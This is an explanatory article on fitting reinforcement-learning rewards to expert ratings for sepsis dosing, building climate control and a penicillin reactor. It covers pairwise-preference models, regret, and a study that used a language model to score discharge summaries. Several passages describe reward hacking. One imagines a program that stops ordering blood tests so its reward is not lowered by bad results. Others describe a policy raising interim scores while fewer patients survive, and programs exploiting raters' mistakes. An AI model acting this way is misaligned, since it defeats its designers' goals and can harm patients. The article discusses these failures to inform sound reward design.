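# Learning goals from expert ratings in sepsis treatment, building climate control and process control

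## Why the goal is hard to write down in these three settings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much numerical reward as possible. It suits problems where a choice made now changes the choices available later, such as how much fluid to give a patient in intensive care, how warm to keep an office before the staff arrive, or how fast to feed a tank of microorganisms. Medicine has no rules that supply the reward, as a board game does, and *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup) argues that crafting a good reward is the bottleneck for clinical use. Buildings and chemical plants have much the same difficulty. Because the obvious reward formulas fail in these settings, one response is to have clinicians, plant experts, building operators or occupants judge sequences of decisions,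 and to fit the reward to their judgements.

### States, actions and rewards

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) set out the standard vocabulary in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each step, the program observes a state, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. The situation then changes, partly by chance, and a reward function assigns a number to the state and action. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one patient stay, plant run or period of building operation, and a segment is a short part of it. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest average total reward per trajectory.

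That total usually discounts the future:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward eighteen steps away counts for about 83 per cent of its full value when γ = 0.99, but 15 per cent when γ = 0.9. Whoever picks γ therefore decides part of the goal, namely how much a later benefit counts.

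Where mistakes do no harm, the program can learn by trial and error in a simulator, and much of the field's success has come that way. Nobody may try out random doses on patients, so medical researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from past records without trying new actions. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explain that these records cover only some combinations of state and action, and that the program may badly overestimate the reward for a combination no clinician ever tried. Process engineers often have an imperfect model of their plant, and real batches are expensive. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe a compromise in which a policy trains at length on an approximate model and then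 adapts to the true dynamics.

### Doses in sepsis

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little blood. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, doctors try to restore the flow with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure. Both treatments can cause harm. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) cite fluid overload in as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients, which raises the risk of fluid in the lungs and respiratory failure, and note that high vasopressor doses are associated with higher mortality.

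In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues framed the dosing problem in a way that most later studies have copied. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps. The state includes vital signs, laboratory values and personal details. The action combines the amount of fluid given during the step with the highest vasopressor dose, each set at one of five levels, which makes 25 possible actions. In a recent version, the top fluid level starts at two litres per step. The four-hour step is more a convention than a medical fact. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen earlier studies, ten of which use only four-hour steps. In its own comparison, policies with one-hour or two-hour steps gave the best overall results under one of two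 training methods.

The obvious reward is survival. Komorowski and colleagues gave a trajectory +100 if the patient was alive ninety days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if not, with no reward at earlier steps. The formula's great merit is that hardly anyone would dispute that survival is better than death. But a three-day trajectory contains eighteen dosing decisions and only one reward, at the end, so the program has to work out from thousands of trajectories which doses mattered. Another problem, which Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) raise in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, is that the formula puts all survivors in one class, whatever their complications and recovery. A patient who goes home well gets the same +100 as one who leaves hospital newly dependent on dialysis.

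Designers have tried to repair this with rewards along the way. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, took an early step in this direction, and their formula is the ancestor of what later papers call the SOFA-lactate reward. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, is a score that rises as organs fail. Lactate is a substance in the blood whose level tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. At each step the reward is

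r = C₀ · [SOFA above zero and unchanged] + C₁ · (change in SOFA) + C₂ · tanh(change in lactate)

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and tanh squeezes large changes into the range from −1 to 1. The weights C are negative, so lasting or worsening organ failure lowers the reward. At the end, survival adds 15 and death subtracts 15. A related formula subtracts the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a summary score for abnormal vital signs, at every step.

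These terms are clinically sensible, but Riachi and colleagues report that the learned policy oddly recommended lower doses for the most severely ill patients. Their explanation, taken from Gottesman and colleagues, is that very sick patients have high SOFA scores and receive heavy treatment, so the reward for their trajectories is low whatever the treatment did for them. The records contain almost no very sick patients whom doctors left untreated, so the data don't show that leaving them untreated would be worse. The reward is not the only cause of such problems. Liu and colleagues found a similar bias against aggressive treatment and traced it to the description of the state. If the program groups healthier patients with sicker ones, it learns that those who received less treatment did better.

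Designers can add rewards during a patient's stay without changing which policy is best for survival. They choose any function Φ of the state, such as an estimate of the patient's chance of survival, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. This works because the intermediate terms cancel along a trajectory. Riachi and colleagues point out that the SOFA-lactate formula does not have this form. It changes the goal, so a policy can in principle gain reward by improving scores during the stay even if fewer patients survive.

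Liu and colleagues compared a reward for survival alone with one that also counted, every four hours, the change in a predicted risk of death. For the same patients, the second reward lowered the average fluid recommendation from 485 to 419 millilitres per step, or 13.6 per cent. Small changes in reward weights can alter a policy profoundly, according to *medR* (2026). Giving a program more control could lead to stranger failures. Riachi and colleagues imagine a program that also orders tests and earns less reward when results are bad. It might stop ordering blood tests, because a worsening infection that no test detects would not reduce its reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means collecting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose.

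### Setpoints in a building

A heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) system heats or cools each part of a building towards a target temperature, called a setpoint. The decision problem is to choose the setpoints through the day. The state might include indoor and outdoor temperatures, the weather forecast, the time of day, the electricity price and the number of people inside. Walls and floors store heat, so a setpoint chosen at six in the morning still affects room temperatures at nine.

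Two things matter, energy and comfort, and the usual formula simply adds them up:

r = −(energy used) − w · (degrees outside the comfort band)

In building climate control, the designer has to choose a weight w, the number of kilowatt-hours that one degree of discomfort for one hour is worth. Suppose that a lower setpoint saves 6 kilowatt-hours over one hour and leaves the rooms 1.5 degrees too cold. The saving is worthwhile if 1.5w is less than 6, so the controller would lower the setpoint if the designer chose a w of 3 but not if they chose 5. Few people could say which number matches their own preference, and the person who pays the energy bill may give a different answer from someone who works in the cold rooms.

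The comfort term also has faults. Air temperature leaves out draughts, humidity, sunlight and clothing. Adding up the deviations across rooms makes ten rooms that are each 0.2 degrees too cold count the same as one room that is 2 degrees too cold, though people in the ten rooms probably wouldn't notice. Squaring the deviations before adding them makes the single room count ten times as much as the ten rooms together. Both rules are easy to program, but readings from energy meters and thermometers don't show which one matches the occupants' experience.

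### Feed rate in a penicillin reactor

Operators of a fed-batch reactor start with some material, add more during the run, and take out the product at the end. Penicillin production has been the standard test case for decades, and *Meta-learning for sample-efficient Bayesian optimisation of fed-batch processes* (2026) calls it prototypical. Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, use a simulated reactor of this kind. Its state is the concentrations of biomass (the microorganisms), substrate (their food) and penicillin, plus the volume of liquid. The controller's only action is to set the feed rate every minute. The aim is to produce as much penicillin as possible in a fixed time while keeping biomass below 3.7 moles per litre so that the organisms get enough oxygen. Each time step above that limit is a constraint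 violation.

The conflict between now and later is visible in the equation for the penicillin concentration P:

dP/dt = v · X − (u/V) · P

X is the biomass concentration, v a constant, u the feed rate and V the volume. Penicillin forms in proportion to the biomass. Feeding immediately lowers the penicillin concentration P by diluting the product already in the tank, but it also grows the biomass that will make more penicillin later. A controller that maximized P over only the next minute would therefore never feed. Feeding too much is also harmful, because high substrate concentrations slow growth.

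The hand-written reward of Gerold and colleagues is the current penicillin concentration, minus the square of the latest change in feed rate (to keep the control smooth), minus a constraint-violation penalty with a weight of 20. It does not include substrate, so a minute with an overfed tank gets the same reward as a minute with a healthy one if the penicillin level is equal. The researchers saw some learning programs get stuck in a pattern of heavy feeding. The total reward over a whole batch does reflect the damage, since overfed organisms end up making less penicillin. The formula therefore has the right aim but gives poor guidance toward it, and the program may settle on a mediocre policy before it finds a good one. A process expert can object as soon as they see the substrate level climb.

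### Four ways to obtain a goal

Designers writing a reward by hand can ask clinicians or operators what matters and turn the answers into terms and weights, but the weights remain the weak point. Riachi and colleagues describe a project by Cheng and colleagues on ordering blood tests for patients with sepsis or kidney failure. Its reward combined organ failure, whether a treatment followed the test, how informative the result was, and cost. The designers had reasons for choosing these objectives, but they took the balance between them from existing practice, adjusting the weights until the policy ordered about as many tests as the clinicians in the records had.

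Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people did, assuming that they acted more or less optimally. Tan and colleagues doubt that assumption in medicine, where expertise and hospital protocols vary. A deeper problem is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Riachi and colleagues cite an example from work by Yu and colleagues on sedation and mechanical ventilation. A reward with seven inferred weights led to a policy that matched the clinicians' sedation choices 54.2 per cent of the time, while a reward with seven equal weights led to a 53.5 per cent match, even though the two sets of weights were very different. In process control, the expert can be an algorithm. Bloor and colleagues cite a crystallisation study that inferred its policy from model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly uses a model of the process to optimise the next stretch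 of actions.

People can also judge behaviour that they did not produce, by giving a score, making a comparison or overriding an action. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that such ratings are much easier to give than good demonstrations and do not require the rater to perform the task well. Gerold and colleagues showed a process expert pairs of ten-minute segments from simulated runs and asked which was better for controlling the reactor. They turned the expert's habits into automatic rules for clear-cut pairs and left the rest to human judgement, including the choice between more penicillin now and more biomass for later. A reward is then statistically fitted to these choices so that the preferred segments tend to get higher totals, without the expert having to name a weight. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) stresses that the work is slow because someone must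 study two trajectories for each answer. Kaufmann and colleagues also relay a warning from the wider debate that a program may learn to exploit the raters' mistakes.

Tan and colleagues avoid the labour by using a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, in place of the expert. The model scored each course of treatment from 1 to 5, based on the summary that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital and a few facts such as the length of stay. Three clinicians scored a sample of 150 summaries as a check. This method makes it practical to collect tens of thousands of ratings. But the reward is then based on the model's reading of a doctor's account, not on the care itself, and the researchers acknowledge that both the account and the reading can introduce bias.

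Tan and colleagues used only past records, Gerold and colleagues used only a simulated reactor, and work on learned rewards for buildings has been limited to simulations and small-scale studies.

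## How ratings are turned into a reward function

The method of fitting a reward to ratings is much the same for courses of treatment, reactor runs and office temperatures. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the version that most later studies follow and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

### From choices to rewards

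A rater looks at two segments, σ¹ and σ², and picks the better one. The program adds up the learned reward, written r̂, over the L steps of each segment, where s and a are the state and action at each step:

G(σ) = r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(s_L, a_L)

It then converts the difference between the two totals into a predicted probability that the rater prefers σ¹:

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(σ¹) − G(σ²)))

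Here ≻ means "preferred to" and e is about 2.718. This is the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose two segments each cover twelve hours of sepsis treatment in three four-hour steps. The current r̂ assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 to the steps of the first segment, and 1, 0.5 and −0.5 to those of the second. The totals are 2 and 1, so the formula predicts that a clinician will prefer the first segment 73 per cent of the time.

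Early in training, r̂ is little better than guesswork. The program improves it by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the predictions give low probability to the answers that people actually gave:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ₂ ln P(σ² ≻ σ¹)]

The sum runs over all rated pairs, and ln is the natural logarithm. The label μ₁ is 1 if the rater chose the first segment and 0 if the rater chose the second, and μ₂ is the reverse. In the sepsis example, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the clinician chooses the first segment and 1.31 if they choose the second. The function r̂ may be a weighted sum of a few measurements or a large neural network. The program makes many small adjustments to it until the loss stops falling.

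When several people rate the same pair, μ₁ and μ₂ can be the shares who chose each segment. If 60 per cent choose the first, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 60 per cent, which requires the segments' total rewards to differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A 95/5 split requires a difference of 2.94. The model therefore represents disagreement as near-indifference. That is reasonable if the two treatments are about equally good and everyone finds the choice hard. But if six of ten clinicians are convinced the first treatment is right and the other four are convinced it is dangerous, the difference is still 0.41, and training a policy on this reward will give the choice little weight.

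The formula also implies that raters hardly ever err when one segment is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This matters most for lopsided votes, because random answers alone would give the worse segment 5 per cent of the vote. A 95/5 split therefore implies that every non-random answer favoured the better segment, which no finite difference between the segments' totals can fit exactly. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, instead divide the difference between the totals by a "temperature", with a higher temperature implying more mistakes.

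Perfectly consistent answers cause a similar problem, because the program can always lower the loss a little by pushing the totals further apart. Designers therefore add a penalty. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses one that discourages large rewards and abrupt changes from one step to the next.

Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally if the segments have the same length, so the predicted preferences don't change. This is harmless in a reactor where every batch lasts equally long, but it can be disastrous where the policy influences when a trajectory ends, as with a hospital stay. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a game that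 subtracts one point per step until the player reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead of −1, the policy that maximizes it never reaches the goal.

Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward and trained the policy at the same time. As the policy improved, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the program refitted the reward. Most raters were contractors with no knowledge of the method, who watched clips of one to two seconds and needed three to five seconds per pair. About 700 answers were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. In a separate test with computer-generated answers, collecting ratings only at the start of training gave poor results. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

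This is a serious limitation for sepsis, where clinicians can rate only past treatments. Engineers with a simulated reactor can collect new ratings whenever their experts are willing to give them.

### Scores, choices, rankings and ties

A choice between two segments carries at most one bit of information. It shows which segment is better but not by how much, which the program can estimate only by combining many choices. Other kinds of rating carry more information but take the expert more effort.

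| Kind of rating | What the program can infer | What the expert has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical score | How good one trajectory is, and its order relative to every other one on the same scale | Study one trajectory, and use the scale in the same way across cases and days |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two is better | Study two trajectories and make one decision |
| Ranking of five | The order of all ten pairs | Study five trajectories and keep them all in mind |
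| Tie | The two totals are close | Study two trajectories and decide that any difference is too small to matter |
| "Can't compare" | Usually nothing, because researchers discard the pair | Study two trajectories and admit defeat |

An expert who scores 100 trajectories implies an order for up to 4,950 pairs, though on a scale from 1 to 5 at least 950 of those pairs must be ties. A greater concern is that an expert's 4 on Monday may not mean the same as their 4 on Friday, or as a colleague's 4. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare consistently much more easily than they could score consistently. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, likewise note that people have difficulty giving reliable numerical rewards.

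Even perfectly accurate scores don't always work better than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues tested this by giving the program the true total reward of each clip as its score. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

Comparisons also suit experts who recognise good work but cannot fully explain it. Bewley and colleagues make this argument for fast-jet pilots, and add that several experts can contribute comparisons without first agreeing on a scoring system. The argument is plausible and would also apply to intensive care doctors and plant operators. But the researchers did not test it on pilots, whose time would have been expensive, and used formulas to generate the preferences instead.

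The Plackett-Luce model, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings, treats a ranking of five segments as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best of the five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. Ranking may be efficient for short clips, but few clinicians could hold five three-day hospital stays in mind at once.

For a tie, μ₁ and μ₂ are both 0.5, which pulls the two totals together. A tie therefore carries information, and an interface should record it separately from "can't compare". A clinician who thinks the records are too thin to judge is not saying that two treatments are equally good.

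Experts can also give reasons for their choices. Nayak and colleagues asked people to compare 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and to tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The program then had to predict both the choices and the reasons. Adding the learned reward to a hand-written one raised the share of successful drives from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent. Because the comparison was with the hand-written reward alone, this result supports using human ratings but doesn't show that the reasons helped. Still, ticking a reason takes an expert only a second or two once they have studied the pair.

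### Do people judge by the sum?

Adding up rewards over a segment assumes that people judge the segment only by what happens in it. Knox and colleagues call this the partial return model and think it is wrong. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car already heading for the wall swerves and escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a loss of reward, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first. Most people would presumably prefer the second. A clinician might similarly object to a segment in which the patient's blood pressure is fine but fluid is building up.

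The alternative that Knox and colleagues propose is that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that one could expect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) the highest total that one could expect after taking action a there. The regret of a segment is then

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

where the sum runs over the steps t of the segment. The predicted probability is

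P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(σ²) − regret(σ¹)))

The best action always has a regret of zero. Suppose a driver loses 50 points for a crash and 5 for a scrape. In the first clip, the driver starts in a safe position, worth 0, and makes a crash unavoidable, so the regret is 50. In the second, a scrape is the best possible outcome and the driver only scrapes the car, so the regret is 0. The regret model predicts with near certainty that people will prefer the second clip. The summed-reward model gives a 99 per cent chance that they will prefer the first, because that clip ends before the crash and no points have yet been lost.

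To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a simple delivery game. Players lost a point or two for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and earned 50 for reaching the destination. After excluding people who had not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On answers set aside for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answers people actually gave. The regret model describes people better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

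The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, but with 180 or more, rewards learned under either model always did. The choice therefore deserves more attention in a study with only a few dozen expert comparisons than in one with thousands.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a small robot study that fits the same pattern. Five volunteers compared clips of robot movements, with each clip's true total reward shown on the screen as a tiebreaker. For one kind of pair, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect.

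The two models also treat luck differently. A patient can die after good treatment or recover after reckless treatment. Under the summed-reward model, the rater gives the good treatment a lower rating because the patient died, while under the regret model, the rater considers only whether the decision was sound. Real clinicians may do either, and which they do could depend largely on whether the researchers let them see the patient's outcome.

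Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that researchers can influence whether people judge segments by summed reward or by regret. Showing participants either quantity for each segment moved their answers towards the matching preference model, and so did training them to calculate it. Only the training in summed reward carried over when people were trained in one game and tested in another. The researchers suspect this was because calculating regret tired people.

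Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but the change was not statistically significant. Each group had only nine people, so the exact effect sizes mean little. Still, asking clinicians which patient did better is likely to produce a different learned reward from asking which patient received better care, so published reports should include the question's wording.

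The regret model has a weakness too, because it assumes that raters know what the best action would have been. That is reasonable in a delivery game, but in sepsis treatment the best dose is what researchers hope to find out. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) therefore make the less demanding assumption that raters add up the rewards in the segment and then guess how well the policy they are watching would do from there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related model by Marklund and Van Roy, in which people add the reward they anticipate after the segment's end to the reward they have seen.

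Much of the evidence for reward learning comes from experiments in which a formula replaces the human rater. Bewley and colleagues and Metcalf and colleagues both generated answers from summed reward, then fitted a model that assumes answers are produced that way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that such answers do not match human judgements of short segments. Such experiments can show that a fitting method works when its assumption holds, but they provide no evidence that it holds for doctors or engineers.

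### Which step was at fault?

Suppose a clinician compares two three-day hospital stays, with eighteen dosing decisions each, and rejects one because of a single dose on the second morning. The program learns only that the other stay should have a higher total reward, not which dose led to the rejection. This is called the credit problem. If r̂ stored a separate number for every combination of state and action, minimizing the loss would lower all eighteen rewards in the rejected stay by the same amount, including those for the seventeen good decisions.

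The program can work out which decisions led to a rating only by combining many ratings. If large fluid doses at normal blood pressure appear repeatedly in rejected stays, while the other decisions appear in rejected and preferred stays alike, the program gradually assigns a lower reward to the large doses. This works less well if certain decisions nearly always occur together. If doctors usually start a vasopressor in the same four hours in which they cut back fluids, the ratings may not be enough to determine which of the two the clinician disliked.

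Bewley and colleagues make the two stages explicit. They first estimate one overall value for each flight from the comparisons, then divide that value among the moments of the flight using a tree of simple rules that check, for example, whether the aircraft is below a certain height. An expert can read the tree and spot a rule that penalizes the wrong thing.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the way r̂ scores each step without information about what the step leads to. They first trained the program to predict the next state, which requires no ratings, and then fitted the reward. On three simulated walking and running tasks, their method did as well with 50 computer-generated answers as earlier methods did with 500. On two tasks with a robot arm, one version of the method failed completely. The idea is attractive for hospitals because they have many more patient records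 than ratings.

Shorter segments leave fewer steps that could explain a rating, but they also cut off the consequences. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, and that using single frames would have required many more comparisons. Raters needed some time to understand the situation even in very short clips, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this no longer took up most of the rating time.

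Assmus and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating a policy's value from segments is no more than

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

L is again the segment length, N is the total number of steps the rater views, γ is the discount factor, and ν is the largest error in the rater's guess about what happens after the segment ends. The first term grows with L because longer segments mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. The second shrinks because the rater has less to guess. With γ = 0.9, lengthening segments from 5 to 20 steps doubles the first term and reduces the second from 66 to 14 per cent of ν.

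The best segment length therefore depends on how much time the experts have and how well they can foresee consequences. In a simulated running task, the best segments became longer as the researchers increased the viewing budget, as the formula predicts. The raters in that task were again formulas, and no one has a good estimate of ν for an intensive care doctor. Segment length also matters in the penicillin reactor, because overfeeding causes damage only later.

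### Fitting the policy without a reward function

The usual procedure first fits a reward function and then searches for a policy that earns high reward. Some methods skip the first stage and adjust the policy directly so that it is more likely to produce the preferred segments than the others. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives the two usual reasons for this: people may not judge segments by summed reward, and the policy search requires heavy computation.

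Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derive such a method from the regret model. They start from a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. In this setting, the best policy π* and the regret of an action have a simple relationship:

V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = −α ln π*(a | s)

Here π*(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α sets how much randomness the designer wants. An action that the best policy would often take has low regret, and one that it would hardly ever take has high regret. Hejna and colleagues put this expression into the preference formula, so that the score of a segment becomes

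Σ γ^t α ln π(a_t | s_t)

The reward no longer appears, so the program can minimise the same cross-entropy loss by adjusting the policy π directly. Suppose the current policy gives the two doses in one segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in another 0.3 and 0.2. With α and γ both equal to 1, comparing the segments' scores amounts to comparing 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 with 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first segment is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.06), or 77 per cent. If a clinician prefers the second segment, the program makes that segment's doses more probable.

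The method also settles the zero point, which was otherwise left open, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1. On simulated robot-arm tasks with computer-generated preferences, it matched earlier methods while running 1.6 times as fast, and with more preferences per segment it beat them on five of six tasks. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar formula for whole trajectories and for choices at a single moment, which are easier to collect.

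In medicine, the main difficulty is limited data. Hejna and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy if it has unlimited preferences and people judge by regret. With a finite set of records, many policies fit the ratings equally well, including some that give high probability to actions nobody in the data took. The designer therefore has to add a term that keeps the policy close to recorded practice.

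Other direct methods need a constant supply of new ratings. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which needs comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour after each update. In their robot experiments, even the rival methods that compared whole trajectories in 45 pairs per update used 225,000 simulated answers in a single training run of 100 updates, more than any hospital or chemical plant could supply.

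A separate reward function also has advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that researchers can test it in isolation, and that the program can use it to learn from trajectories nobody has rated. An engineer can also keep the same reward and train a new policy when a pump is replaced or a building gets better windows. A directly fitted policy mixes the experts' judgements about the goal with the behaviour of the old equipment, so the engineer may have to ask for the ratings again.

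## Scoring whole patient stays to learn a sepsis treatment goal

Tan and colleagues developed a method called Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR). Using only past records, they first fitted a reward to ratings of 25,370 intensive care stays and then trained a dosing policy on that reward. The language model GPT-OSS-120B rated the stays from their discharge summaries and was not given the step-by-step record of measurements and doses.

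### From discharge summary to score

The stays come from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To qualify, a patient had to meet the current definition of sepsis, spend between 12 hours and 21 days in intensive care, and have a discharge summary dated within 14 days of leaving the unit. The researchers acknowledge that this favours well-documented stays.

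Each patient's treatment record covers at most 72 hours, from 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to 48 hours after it, but the summary covers the whole hospital stay. A second infection in the third week can therefore lower the score of a stay, and with it the reward for doses the patient received in the first three days.

The researchers kept the parts of the summary in which doctors interpret events, such as the hospital course and the condition at discharge, and removed laboratory tables and imaging reports. They added a short header with the patient's dialysis status at admission and discharge, first SOFA score and length of stay. The model then chose a score from this scale:

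| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden or early death, possibly with elements that could have gone differently |
| 2 | Death after a long or expected decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting harm, such as new dependence on dialysis, or discharge to a hospice |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery and significant remaining illness |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also gave each summary a relevance score between 0 and 1 for how much information it contained about sepsis treatment. A summary that described fluids, vasopressors and blood pressure in detail could get 0.9 or more, and one that was mostly about an unrelated illness would get much less. In the published example, a man with low blood pressure needed norepinephrine briefly, received two coronary stents and went home. The model gave him a 4, with a relevance of 0.82, and wrote that he had "only chronic heart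 failure limitations". His heart failure seems to be why he got a 4 instead of a 5, although different doses of fluid would almost certainly not have cured it.

The researchers set much of the goal themselves in their instructions to the model. Dialysis that began in hospital and continued at discharge "strongly favors" a score of 3, while long-standing dialysis should not lower the score by itself. Going home generally counts as a good recovery. These clinical judgements are sensible, but the researchers chose them, just as designers choose the weights in a hand-written formula.

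The three clinicians who checked 150 of the summaries used the same scale as the model on the same kind of text, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the model applies the scale as a doctor would. It doesn't show whether doctors would have designed this scale, or whether they would rank the treatments the same way after studying the charts.

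### From scores to doses

The program samples pairs of stays with different scores. It fits the reward with a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss in which each pair adds

w · ln(1 + e^(m − (G(τ¹) − G(τ²))))

Here τ¹ is the stay with the higher score, τ² is the other stay, and G is again the total learned reward. If w were 1 and m were 0, this would be the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Tan and colleagues instead set

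w = Δ · η₁ · η₂ and m = m₀ + αΔ

where Δ is the difference between the two scores, η₁ and η₂ are the relevance scores, and m₀ and α are constants.

The weight w is larger for pairs whose scores are further apart and whose relevance is higher. If a stay with a score of 5 and a relevance of 0.9 is paired with one that has a score of 2 and a relevance of 0.8, the weight is (5 − 2) × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. If the second stay has a score of 4 and a relevance of 0.5, the weight is only 0.45. The margin m also grows with the difference in scores, so the totals must differ by more to keep the loss low. With m₀ = 0 and α = 1, if two scores differ by 3 but the higher-scored stay's total is only 1 greater, the loss before weighting is 2.13, compared with 0.31 without the margin. The loss also includes the usual penalty on large rewards.

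This arithmetic treats the scale as evenly spaced, so the step from 2 to 3, which separates death from survival, counts the same as the step from 4 to 5. An expert who compares two treatments never has to say how much better one is, but here the category numbers fix the size of that difference.

The length of the stay may also affect the learned reward, because G is a sum over steps. Survivors spent a median of 58 hours in intensive care and patients who died spent 97, so many survivors have fewer steps within the 72-hour window. The fit could separate some pairs by making the reward for every step slightly negative.

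The reward function is a small neural network whose inputs are 48 measurements and one of the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The highest fluid level covers everything above 520 millilitres in four hours, so the program treats two litres the same as just over half a litre. After fitting, the researchers cut off extreme values and rescaled each step's reward to between −1 and 1.

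They then trained the policy with conservative Q-learning. The program learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward after giving dose a in state s, and the policy picks the dose with the highest estimate. To hold down the estimates for doses that no doctor tried, conservative Q-learning adds a penalty, which in its usual form is

ln Σ e^Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all 25 doses a′, and a is the dose the patient received. If all the estimates are 0, the penalty is ln 25 = 3.2. If one untried dose instead has an estimate of 5, the penalty rises to 5.1, and the program can reduce it by lowering that estimate. The researchers used the same algorithm and settings for every reward they compared, so that differences between the policies would come from the rewards.

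### What the learned reward tracks

In the 20% of stays held back for testing, the average learned reward rose steadily with the model's score. The rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 means that both measures rank the stays in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

To test whether the reward tracks outcomes that matter to patients, the researchers correlated each stay's total reward with six such outcomes. These included support-free days, which are days in the first week when the patient was alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. They also included shock resolution, defined as twelve hours without vasopressors or low blood pressure, and a discharge score that runs from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home.

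| Outcome | CN-PR | CN-PR without relevance weights | Survival only | SOFA-lactate | NEWS2 | CN-PR with shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −0.57 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.03 |
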